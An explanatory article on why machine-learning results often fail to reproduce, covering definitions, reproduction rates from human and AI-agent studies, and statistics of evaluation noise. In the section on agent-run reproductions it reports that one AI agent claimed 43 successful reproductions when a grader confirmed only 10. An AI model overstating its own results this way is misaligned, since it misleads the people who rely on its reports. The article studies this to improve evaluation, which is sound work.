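# Unreproducible exploratory results in machine learning and their use in products without systematic testing

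## The basic terms: experiments, reproduction and deployment

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of what people know about it comes from experiments in which researchers train a model, measure how well it does and publish the figure. Other researchers then build on the technique, and companies and hospitals put it to use. A published result may be about a method, such as whether one way of training works better than another, or about a particular model, such as whether it is accurate, safe or biased.

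Some of these results fail when other researchers try to reproduce them. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) cite more than a dozen studies that undercut earlier claims in the field, and concede that nobody knows how much of the literature has the same problem. The problem is partly that so much of the work is at an early stage. An exploratory result comes from work in which the researchers were still choosing the hypothesis, settings or measures while they examined the data. A confirmatory study tests a hypothesis with a measure and an analysis that the researchers fixed before they saw the results. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, points out that machine learning papers do not always make clear which kind of work they are reporting.

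### How a machine learning experiment works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples called the training set. A good score on those same examples is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a straight line fitted to data. The line can never do worse on that data than a model that always predicts the same constant, even if the data are pure noise, because a line with zero slope is a constant. More complicated models usually score better on training data, regardless of what they have learned.

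So researchers hold back some examples, the test set, and keep them out of training. What they want to know is the generalization error, the average error on future cases. If future inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ come from a distribution $p(x,y)$, and $L(y, f(x))$ is the penalty when the model $f$ answers $f(x)$, the generalization error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[L(y, f(x))\right].$$

Nobody has access to $p(x,y)$, so researchers average the penalty over $M$ test items instead:

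$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\left(y^{(m)}, f(x^{(m)})\right).$$

If the test items come from the same distribution as the future cases, this estimate is unbiased, which means it can be too high or too low but is right on average. The Edinburgh notes describe the shared distribution as a big assumption that is usually false, because the world changes.

The researcher also has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the parameters). A simple method is to try several values and keep the best. If the researcher compares them on the test set, the variant with the best score will often have done well on those particular items by chance, and it will tend to do worse on new ones. Researchers therefore usually compare variants on a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use the test set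 only at the end.

People who know this rule still break it gradually. The Edinburgh notes describe a competitor on Kaggle, a site that runs prediction contests, who understood the danger but still drifted into fitting the public test set. He was second on the public leaderboard, but fell below one of the baselines when Kaggle re-ranked everyone on a second, hidden test set. A baseline is the existing method against which researchers compare a new one, and it can be as simple as always guessing the average.

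Training also involves chance, because the parameters typically start from random values and the program feeds in the examples in a random order. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so running the same code with the same seed repeats them. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) note in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* that different hardware and software can round the same arithmetic differently, so the results may still differ slightly.

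A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many teams use to compare systems. MMLU, one well-known example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and chief executives quote their companies' scores on it to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Statistical theory calls for strictly limiting access to the test set, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where popular ones get millions of downloads. The scores matter a great deal because the main justification for a new method is that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, a convention that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as the field's "iron rule".

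### An invented example

Suppose a team trains one model with a new training method and one with the old method, the baseline, using a single run for each. They score both models on a benchmark of 1,000 test items. The new method gets 812 items right (81.2%) and the baseline gets 804 (80.4%), so the team's claim that the new method is better rests on a net difference of eight items.

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) divides such an experiment into outcome, analysis and interpretation. The outcome is each model's raw list of answers. The analysis turns each list into a figure, here 81.2% or 80.4%. The interpretation is the team's conclusion from these figures that the new method is better. All three depend on the team's own code, the data and how they cleaned it, the hyperparameters, the seed, the software libraries and the hardware. Another team may lack any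 of these, or may change one without noticing.

The comparison is also exploratory, even if it was done carefully. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) place a method's first evaluation, in the article that introduces it, on the exploratory side.

### Reproduction, replication and external validation

Reproduction means rerunning the authors' code on their data, or following their description closely, to obtain the reported numbers. In the invented example, a second team would download the code, set the same seed and check whether it gets 81.2% and 80.4%.

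Replication means testing the same conclusion with new runs, new data or a new implementation. The second team might train both methods again with ten fresh seeds, or try them on another benchmark. They would check whether the new method still comes out ahead, without expecting to see 81.2% again. A ranking can stay the same even when the scores change. ImageNet was the central image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, and researchers later built a deliberately different dataset of the same size, full of noisy material from the web, and retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute's essay, the designs finished in the same order, although accuracy figures generally do not carry over from one dataset to another.

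External validation, a term from medicine, means testing a finished model on data from places, people or times that played no part in building it. It is different from using a validation set, which researchers do while they are still building the model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, contrast external validation with internal validation, in which the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. An ordinary held-out test set therefore gives only internal validation.

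A model can perform much worse on outside data than on the data used to develop it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models that predict cardiovascular disease. Their median c-statistic was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on outside data. The c-statistic is roughly the chance that a model gives a patient who falls ill a higher risk than one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About a third of the drop arose because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart, so not all of the drop reflects a flaw in the models. One good result on outside data is not conclusive either, and Van Calster and colleagues regard it as a snapshot of one place, one period and one group of patients.

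Other writers use these words differently. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes several competing schemes. Some researchers draw no distinction between reproduction and replication. Some use "reproduction" for work with the original code and data and "replication" for work with new data, as above. Others reverse the two terms. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, swapped its two definitions to match the rest of science. Desai and colleagues count 34 definitions and interpretations in Gundersen's survey alone. They also cite a poll at a conference on parallel computing, where only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell repeatability, replicability and reproducibility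 apart.

The confusion affects what people study as "reproducibility". Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers on reproducibility in AI and machine learning by their main concern. Of these, 16.8% were about whether a different team could get the results with the original code and data, and 15.8% were about whether a different team could get them with other code or data. The largest group, at 19.8%, was about how to decide which of two models is better.

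Some cases are hard to classify even with fixed definitions. If a second team rewrites the code in a different programming library but follows the original design, Desai and colleagues still count that as reproduction, while Raff and colleagues' definitions make any use of different code a replication. The team's aim seems the best guide, since reproduction tries to get the published numbers back and replication tests whether the conclusion is true. Current practice mixes the two. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide to a challenge in which AI coding agents try to reproduce every paper from one of the field's main conferences. It lets an agent substitute a similar open model for the one in the paper, provided that the model is not the paper's contribution and the agent records the swap. That is closer to replication, though the challenge calls it reproduction. Agents must label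 an attempt at reduced scale as "toy".

### From idea to product

A result usually starts as an idea that is tried in an experiment, then appears in a preprint, a conference paper, shared code and finally a product. These steps often overlap, and the checks differ a good deal from one to the next.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server. The server screens it for problems such as plagiarism and offensive content, but does not peer-review it, and typically puts it online within a few days. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as a norm in their community. The sample is small, but submission records also suggest that preprinting is common. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), over a quarter of the papers submitted to the 2023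 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) were on arXiv, the main preprint server in computing, before the submission deadline, and over half were there before their authors received reviews. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

A preprint can come out long before the conference. *TopVenues* (2026) found a median gap of 154 days in computer security, a neighbouring field.

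Code can move faster than that. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) followed methods for reinforcement learning (training by reward) into seven open-source frameworks, the shared toolkits that engineers use to train models. Only 45 of the 1,606 papers had methods that reached a framework. For the recent ones among these, the median time between the paper's first public version and the method's arrival in the framework's main branch, the shared copy of its code, was 30.5 days. In five cases the code was added before the preprint appeared. The security figure comes from another field, so the comparison is rough, but a method that becomes popular can evidently be in common tools months before it is presented at a conference. Inclusion is not always an independent endorsement. Of 38 recent methods that only one framework had adopted, 13 were first contributed by one of the paper's own authors.

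The last step is deployment, which means using a model or method in a product, service or institution where its output affects people. Systematic testing means tests that a developer plans before release to cover the range of users, inputs and conditions expected in use, with pass marks set in advance. A benchmark score does not amount to this, so some engineers are wary of new methods. The Edinburgh notes repeat advice that anyone with a practical problem should find a recent paper on that sort of task from a top conference and implement the baseline used for comparison, not the new method. The baseline is probably simpler, and more people have tested it.

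### Three ways a result can fail

Reproduction fails when nobody can regenerate the reported numbers. In the invented example, the first team may have published no code, or forgotten to record the seed or the learning rate, and a second team following the paper gets 79.9% instead of the reported 81.2%. This leaves the conclusion unsupported but does not show that it is false. The new method may well be better, and a fresh experiment could still establish that. Desai and colleagues would give the fresh experiment more weight than a successful rerun of the old one.

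In other cases a result can be reproduced exactly and the conclusion is still wrong. In the invented example, the eight-item lead may reappear on every rerun with the same seed and the same 1,000 items, but vanish with new seeds. Desai and colleagues describe a real case, a 2017 study that reported 91% accuracy at identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Two other researchers later examined the method and found data leakage, which is the use in training or model selection of information that would not be available in real use. The original team had in effect tuned the model's inputs using the test data, and the paper was retracted. Rerunning the analysis without examining it would not have exposed the fault, because leaked information inflates the test score on every run. Desai and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reproduces a study to check that the implementation is correct, and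 they treat a rerun alone as much weaker evidence.

A conclusion can also be true and still fail in use. Suppose the new training method beats the old one on ten seeds and on four benchmarks, and a company then uses it in a product whose customers write in dialects that none of the benchmarks contain. The research was sound, but it did not cover those customers. Desai and colleagues describe models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that scored up to 0.931, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, on test images from the hospital systems that had supplied the training data. They did significantly worse at other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital an image came from with more than 99.95% accuracy. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this was a useful clue as long as the images came from the same hospitals. Desai and colleagues class this as a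 failure to replicate. It is equally a failed external validation, which is a more informative description for a hospital thinking of buying such a system.

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) makes a similar division, based on whether a result holds under technically, statistically and conceptually identical conditions. Not every result can be checked in all these ways. Outsiders usually lack both the data and the computing power to repeat the training of the largest language models, and sometimes they cannot inspect the finished model either. They can rerun an existing evaluation or design a new one, but they cannot find out whether a second training run would produce a model that behaves the same way.

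## How often published results can be reproduced

Estimates of the share of machine learning papers that others can reproduce range from below 10% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the researchers' methods. Some worked through papers by hand, while others gave each paper to an AI agent with a fixed budget. Some counted a paper as reproduced if they could confirm one of its claims, while others required nearly all of them.

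### Attempts by hand

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), by Edward Raff, lead author of the 2024 survey of reproducibility papers, covers 255 papers he had tried to implement, the oldest from 1984. Raff wrote his own code for each paper without using the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and 162 papers, or 64%, met that standard.

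Reproducing a result without the authors' code is harder, but Raff defended the choice in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay in The Gradient. A paper is supposed to pass on what its authors learned, so if nobody can get the result without the code, the paper may have left out something important. The code may also contain a bug that improves the results, and rerunning the code would repeat the bug, so a success in Raff's study is stronger evidence than a successful rerun. A failure is harder to interpret, because the paper may have been right but vague, or Raff may have made a mistake. Raff also chose which papers to implement, so they are not a random sample of the field.

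In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited studies, using the original code and data where these existed. They dropped eight because they could not get the necessary data or hardware. They reproduced half of the remaining 22, six fully and five partly.

Gundersen and colleagues fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that came with both code and data, and 33% of those that came with data alone. The often-quoted 86% must be six studies out of seven, because there were only 22 studies and 11 successes in all. With so few studies, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to sharing code, since authors who tidy up and publish their code may be more careful in other ways.

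Sharing has become much more common, but what authors share is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 random papers from NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. They found that 87% of the papers had released some code, but only 8% had code that the team could locate for every result it traced.

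Studies that rely on a company's language model have a further problem, because the company can change or withdraw the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) identified 18 studies, from two 2024 conferences, that used OpenAI's models and had shared their materials. Only five were in a fit state for a reproduction attempt. Angermeir and colleagues fully reproduced none of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. Five studies are too few to give a useful rate. The other 13 are more informative, because a survey of sharing would have counted them as open even though they were not fit to attempt.

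### Attempts by AI agents

Reproducing papers takes a lot of skilled labour, so the samples are small or took years to build up. In 2026, AI coding agents became good enough to attempt to reproduce thousands of papers.

The biggest reproduction effort so far is the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, run by Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv. According to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants and their agents produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 accepted papers. A logbook is a public record of what the agent ran and the results. Participants worked claim by claim, and a language model then judged each claim based on the logbook. The rules (Hugging Face, 2026) awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one for reproducing it at toy scale.

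Abid reports that at least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers. Participants reproduced everything in 266 papers (12%). At least one claim was false or in dispute in 23% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results in 242. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors had not released what the agent needed or the agent had run only a small test.

Some of the faults that participants found were real. They included a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model on a different loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) from the one its theory analysed. In another paper, padding tokens, the filler that brings text inputs to the same length, had distorted the evaluation. Participants also found counterexamples that emerged too late to show up in short experiments. After the organisers contacted them, several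 authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections.

The second audit covered only the papers chosen for oral presentation at the same conference. ICML chose 168 of its 23,918 submissions in 2026, about 0.7%. SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reviewed all 168 that July. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI's system downloads the code, models and data, sets up the software, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper claim by claim. Only 104 of the papers had public code, and SAI completed 105 reproductions.

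Each paper's score was the share of its checkable claims that SAI reproduced. Only 34 papers scored above 40%, and only eight above 80%. News reports differ on the total number of papers scored. 机器之心 uses the 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, uses 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The 92 may be a subset of the 105, since SAI also gave results for papers with at least one, three or five such claims. The percentages are similar with either total. Papers scoring above 40% make up 32% of the 105 or 37% of the 92, and those scoring above 80% make up 8% or 9%.

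More importantly, SAI counted experiments as failures even when the system never started them, cut them short or lacked the hardware to run them. The median paper scored between 28% and 30% with these experiments included, and 机器之心 puts the median at 42% to 50% without them. A good part of the shortfall therefore comes from claims that the system did not properly test.

SAI found code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken software dependencies, and results that differed from the paper. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, a second AI system that grades the first, but the public code included neither the judge model nor any script that could have produced the table.

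Four papers depended on models that were no longer available, so nobody can rerun those experiments as published. The results may still be correct, and 程 warns against treating irreproducible work as fraud.

SAI also estimated the cost of a complete rerun at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900 per paper, but 17 of the 105 papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants in its challenge, so the median oral would cost more than 400 times the credit. The orals may be more expensive to rerun than the average ICML paper, and participants could also use their own machines, but the difference may help explain why many logbooks stopped at small tests.

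### How much depends on what the authors release

SAI and the ICML challenge took papers regardless of what their authors had released. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much that matters. They sorted NeurIPS 2025 papers into three tiers by what was released and chose 100, roughly a third from each. Papers in the first tier had code, data and weights (the parameters of the trained model), so an agent only had to run the code. Papers in the second had code but no weights, so the agent had to train the model. Papers in the third had no code, so the agent had to write the method from the paper's description.

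For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance for the agent to reproduce, from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the central claim. They set a tolerance for the result and a computing budget of up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. One paper, for example, proposes a way of adapting a vision-language model without the usual backward pass of training. The agent had to run its own experiment and get close to the paper's reported accuracy of 79.42% on one image dataset. A separate language model then graded the logs and outputs, with instructions to treat the agent's own report as unverified.

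Four agents attempted each paper once. The best agent reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) in the first tier and 9 of 33 (27%) in the second. A different agent did best in the third tier, reproducing 5 of 33 (15%). Of all 400 attempts, 18% succeeded.

The groups are small, so the 95% interval around the 41% runs from roughly 26% to 58%. The tiers are also equal in size by design, whereas papers without code make up a much smaller share of NeurIPS papers. Salunkhe and colleagues put 33% of the papers they classified in the first tier, 44% in the second and 13% in the third. Weighting the strongest agent's results by these proportions gives an overall rate of about 30%. This rate applies only to experiments within the 96-hour cap.

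### Failed attempts and false papers

It is tempting to read a 30% success rate as meaning that 70% of papers are wrong. Suppose that a share $q$ of papers report results that a competent team could recover, and that an attempt on one of these papers succeeds with probability $s$. Suppose also that an attempt on any other paper passes by mistake with probability $f$. The success rate that a study observes is then

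$$r = qs + (1-q)f.$$

A study measures only $r$. If $f$ is zero, a rate of 41% could equally mean that every paper is sound and the agent succeeds 41% of the time, or that the agent never fails and 59% of the papers are wrong. Telling these apart requires an estimate of $s$, for instance by having skilled people repeat the same papers under the same conditions. Salunkhe and colleagues did not do this because of the effort involved. In their study, 76 runs followed the paper's method faithfully but still missed the tolerance, and they say they cannot separate the agent's errors from ordinary variation between seeds and hardware.

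In *RECLAIM*, at least, $s$ was clearly well below 1, because attempts failed for reasons unrelated to whether the papers were right. On average, failed attempts stopped after using only 29% of their computing budget. In 63 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. One of the weaker agents, MiniMax-M2.7, failed to install the software for eight papers in the first tier, in five cases because a package had no prebuilt version for the cluster's type of processor. The strongest agent also ran into missing prebuilt packages, and for one paper it solved the problem by building the package from source.

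Better agents would presumably raise the rates. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. They also note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code. CORE-Bench includes only papers already known to be reproducible, so these scores suggest that strong agents seldom fail at a plain rerun when the materials work. If so, a strong agent's failure on a paper with complete materials would be more worrying than most of the failures in *RECLAIM*.

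A study also can't rely on agents to report their own success. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 10. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, underreported its success, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27. The grader also makes mistakes. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing its scores, and their agreement with it on which runs had succeeded was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

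The choice of what to check can also raise the measured reproduction rate. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent turned each paper's claims into a list of targets and matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and varied in numerical accuracy, so the perfect score depends partly on which targets the agent set in each run.

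Some attempts barely test the paper at all. One logbook from the ICML challenge, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, describes giving a model ten maths problems and finding that extra attempts solved none that the first had missed. The logbook presents this as a faithful stand-in for claims about improved reasoning, on the grounds that most ICML papers on language models make such claims. It is hard to see how the result could support or undermine any particular paper. The participant at least labelled the test as toy scale and expected one point per claim instead of two.

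#### When the same claim is verified and falsified

The conflicting verdicts show most clearly how much the outcome depends on the attempt. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second on the challenge's leaderboard with 352 logbooks, recounted the public verdict files and found 405 claims, in 240 papers, with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. The same judge model graded every logbook, so differences between judges cannot explain the conflicts. ProCreations falsified 267 claims, and for 142 of them another participant received a "verified" verdict on exactly the same wording.

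One of these claims is a corollary in *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, a theoretical paper that Tang, another participant, lists as reproduced. The corollary covers a range of values for a parameter $\alpha$, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested $\alpha = 2/3$ on networks of 60 widths and found behaviour that contradicts the corollary. A second participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and got results that agreed with it. That participant also got a result at 0.66 that disagreed, but attributed it to slow convergence.

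The judge graded each logbook on the evidence in it, as its instructions required, and both verdicts are reasonable on that basis. As the commenter put it, "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". But the corollary as stated cannot be both true and false. A count of the verdicts would show one for and one against, although the endpoint test looks like the better experiment. A claim about a whole range is most likely to fail at the edge of that range, and agreement in the middle cannot make up for a failure there.

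A falsification can also be wrong. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, and Abid reports that some failed this review. To falsify a claim, an agent has to test what the paper asserts, under the conditions the paper sets, with code that works. If it gets any of this wrong, it may convincingly contradict a claim that the paper never made.

#### Papers that escape the count

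Most of these studies could not attempt every paper they started with, and the papers left out are unlikely to be typical. SAI completed 105 of 168 orals, and 8 of those scored above 80%. The share of all 168 that would score above 80% is therefore between 5% (8 orals), if none of the other 63 would, and 42% (71 orals), if all of them would. Gundersen and colleagues dropped eight studies, so by the same calculation their 50% could be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

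The extremes are unlikely, but the gap gives authors an incentive to withhold messy code, since publishing it may put them on a list of failures and withholding it may keep them out of the figures. Raff and *RECLAIM* avoid this by attempting to reproduce papers without code, and Hugging Face told agents to do the same. However, *RECLAIM* left out papers that needed paid access to a company's model, the type of study that Angermeir and colleagues found so hard to repeat.

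### The range the evidence supports

The figures are easier to compare with the criteria next to them.

| Study | Papers attempted | Who attempted them | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 | One researcher, with his own code | At least 75% of claims | 64% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 | A research team, with original materials where available | Full or partial reproduction | 50% |
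| | | | Full reproduction | 27% |
| Open Reproductions (Abid) | 2,226 | Volunteers with AI agents | At least one claim | 51% |
| | | | The whole paper | 12% |
| SAI (机器之心) | 105 | A company's AI system | Over 40% of checkable claims | 32% |
| | | | Over 80% of checkable claims | 8% |
| *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe and colleagues) | 100 | The best of four AI agents in each tier | One central result, within a tolerance | 15% to 41% |

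Raff got the highest rate in the table despite setting a fairly strict criterion. He had advantages that the agents lacked. He chose papers he wanted to implement and could return to a difficult one, and many of the older papers would have needed little computing power. The rates from Gundersen and colleagues and the ICML challenge are both about half, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, since one verified claim is a much less strict criterion than partial reproduction of a study.

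A cautious estimate is that people who make a serious attempt can reproduce between half and two thirds of the papers they try, at least in part. Complete reproduction is much rarer. In the studies that looked for it, about a tenth to a quarter of papers were reproduced completely or almost completely. Both ranges describe what people and agents have achieved with limited time and money. The share that could be reproduced with enough of both must be higher, unless the graders passed many bad attempts, but none of these studies shows how much higher.

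These figures are even weaker evidence of how many papers are false. The closest is the 23% of ICML papers with at least one falsified or contested claim, which could be too high or too low. It includes disputes in which the paper may well be right, and a bad claim may be a side issue in a paper whose main result is sound. But it misses any errors in claims that agents never tested at full scale, and some fully reproduced papers may owe their conclusions to a lucky seed that the rerun repeated.

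## Random variation between runs

To find out how much chance contributed to a result, researchers have to repeat the run with different random seeds and measure how much the score varies. The 0.8-point lead in the invented example is good evidence for the new training method only if chance alone would rarely produce a lead that large.

### Where the variation comes from

Chance affects an experiment at several points, roughly in this order:

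1. The initial weights are random.
2. So is the order of the training examples, and the program may also alter the examples at random, for instance by cropping images.
3. Another split of the data into training, validation and test examples would change both what the model learns from and what the test contains.
4. A hyperparameter search tries only some of the possible settings, often at random, and a second search may end on a different learning rate.
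5. Rounding errors can differ even if every seed is the same, because chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.
6. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely ones, so it may get a question right once and wrong the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.
7. The test contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked.

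AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, have additional sources of variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists plugin errors, slow or rate-limited services, and the test software's rules for timeouts and retries.

### The uncertainty of one score

Suppose a test has $n$ questions, and a model answers each one correctly with some probability $p$ that varies from question to question. The tester samples $K$ answers per question and averages everything. If the questions are an independent random draw from a much larger pool, the variance of the average score is, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it,

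$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right).$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, since another sample of questions might have been easier. The other term is the noise in the model's answers. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

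With one answer per question, the two terms add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the model's overall accuracy. A model that scores 50% on a 30-question test therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 18 points either side. Researchers have published many comparisons on tests of this size.

Sampling more answers per question reduces variance, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

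Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the remaining noise. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so on a true/false test with the same even spread of difficulty, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the answer noise but triples $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling cannot reduce that variance.

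The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such groups. They were 1.9 times as large as those from the formula on MGSM, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct ones roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

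### Comparing two models on the same questions

In the invented example, each score has a standard error of about 1.25 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.7 to +4.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a large gain.

That calculation wastes information, because it treats the models as if they had sat different exams. Both answered the same 1,000 items, and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each question before averaging, which removes the noise they share:

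$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar A - \bar B) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

The covariance is large when the models tend to get the same questions wrong, as they usually do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired standard error of the gap was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the invented gap of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 1.25 points instead of 1.8, so it could still easily be noise. It would be better for the team to compute the standard error from its own answer lists, because it is much smaller when two models disagree on very few items.

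Pairing works best together with repeated sampling, because it removes the noise from shared questions and leaves mostly noise from the answers, which averaging can reduce. According to Wang, two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, must differ by about 11 points to reach the 5% significance level with unpaired single answers. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

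### Training seeds

The analysis so far applies to finished models, but the team in the example claims that its training *method* is better, and the same method would have produced a different model with a different seed. If the team trains $R$ models per method and averages their scores, the variance of that average has an additional term, $\tau^2/R$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between models that differ only in their seed.

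A longer test does not remove the variation caused by the training seed. As Wang points out, sampled answers are independent from one question to the next, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long test. But a training seed changes the whole model and can shift its answers to many questions in the same direction. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. On the NQ benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than question and answer noise would explain, but on HellaSwag fewer did, so the seed effect evidently has to be measured for each task.

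The standard calculation for the number of runs, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set out in full, is

$$R \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs on a fixed test and $\Delta$ is the true gain the team wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the two $z$ values add up to about 2.8. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 points and $\Delta$ is 0.8, the result is 6.1, so the team needs about seven runs per method. Halving the gain would quadruple the number of runs needed, to about 25 per method. With a true gain of 0.8 points and only one run of each method, the worse method would score higher about one time in eight.

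Seven runs would be enough to tell which method is better on those 1,000 items, but showing that it is better on questions of that kind in general also requires a large enough sample of questions. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions and with no random variation in answers to the same question, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true gap of 3 points. Under the same assumptions, detecting a gap of 0.8 points takes about 13,600 questions.

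### Early warnings from reinforcement learning

Concern about seeds grew in reinforcement learning, where runs vary more than usual because the program's early actions determine what data it learns from. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Many researchers at the time reported averages over five seeds or fewer, and some published only their best runs, which adds bias to already noisy results.

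One striking split shows that this can happen, but not how often. A sound test at the 5% level should flag about one in twenty splits of identical runs. *GEP-PG* (2018) checked this more systematically with larger groups. The researchers ran one algorithm 40 times, compared random groups of 20 runs, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. On a simple car-driving task, a t-test never found a spurious difference, and a second method found one in at most 5.1% of comparisons. Using 20 seeds per group had largely removed the problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) addressed how to choose the number of seeds more generally.

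The choice of implementation also affected results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm on the running robot with the same hyperparameters and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. Running more seeds would have made each average more precise but would not have explained why they differed.

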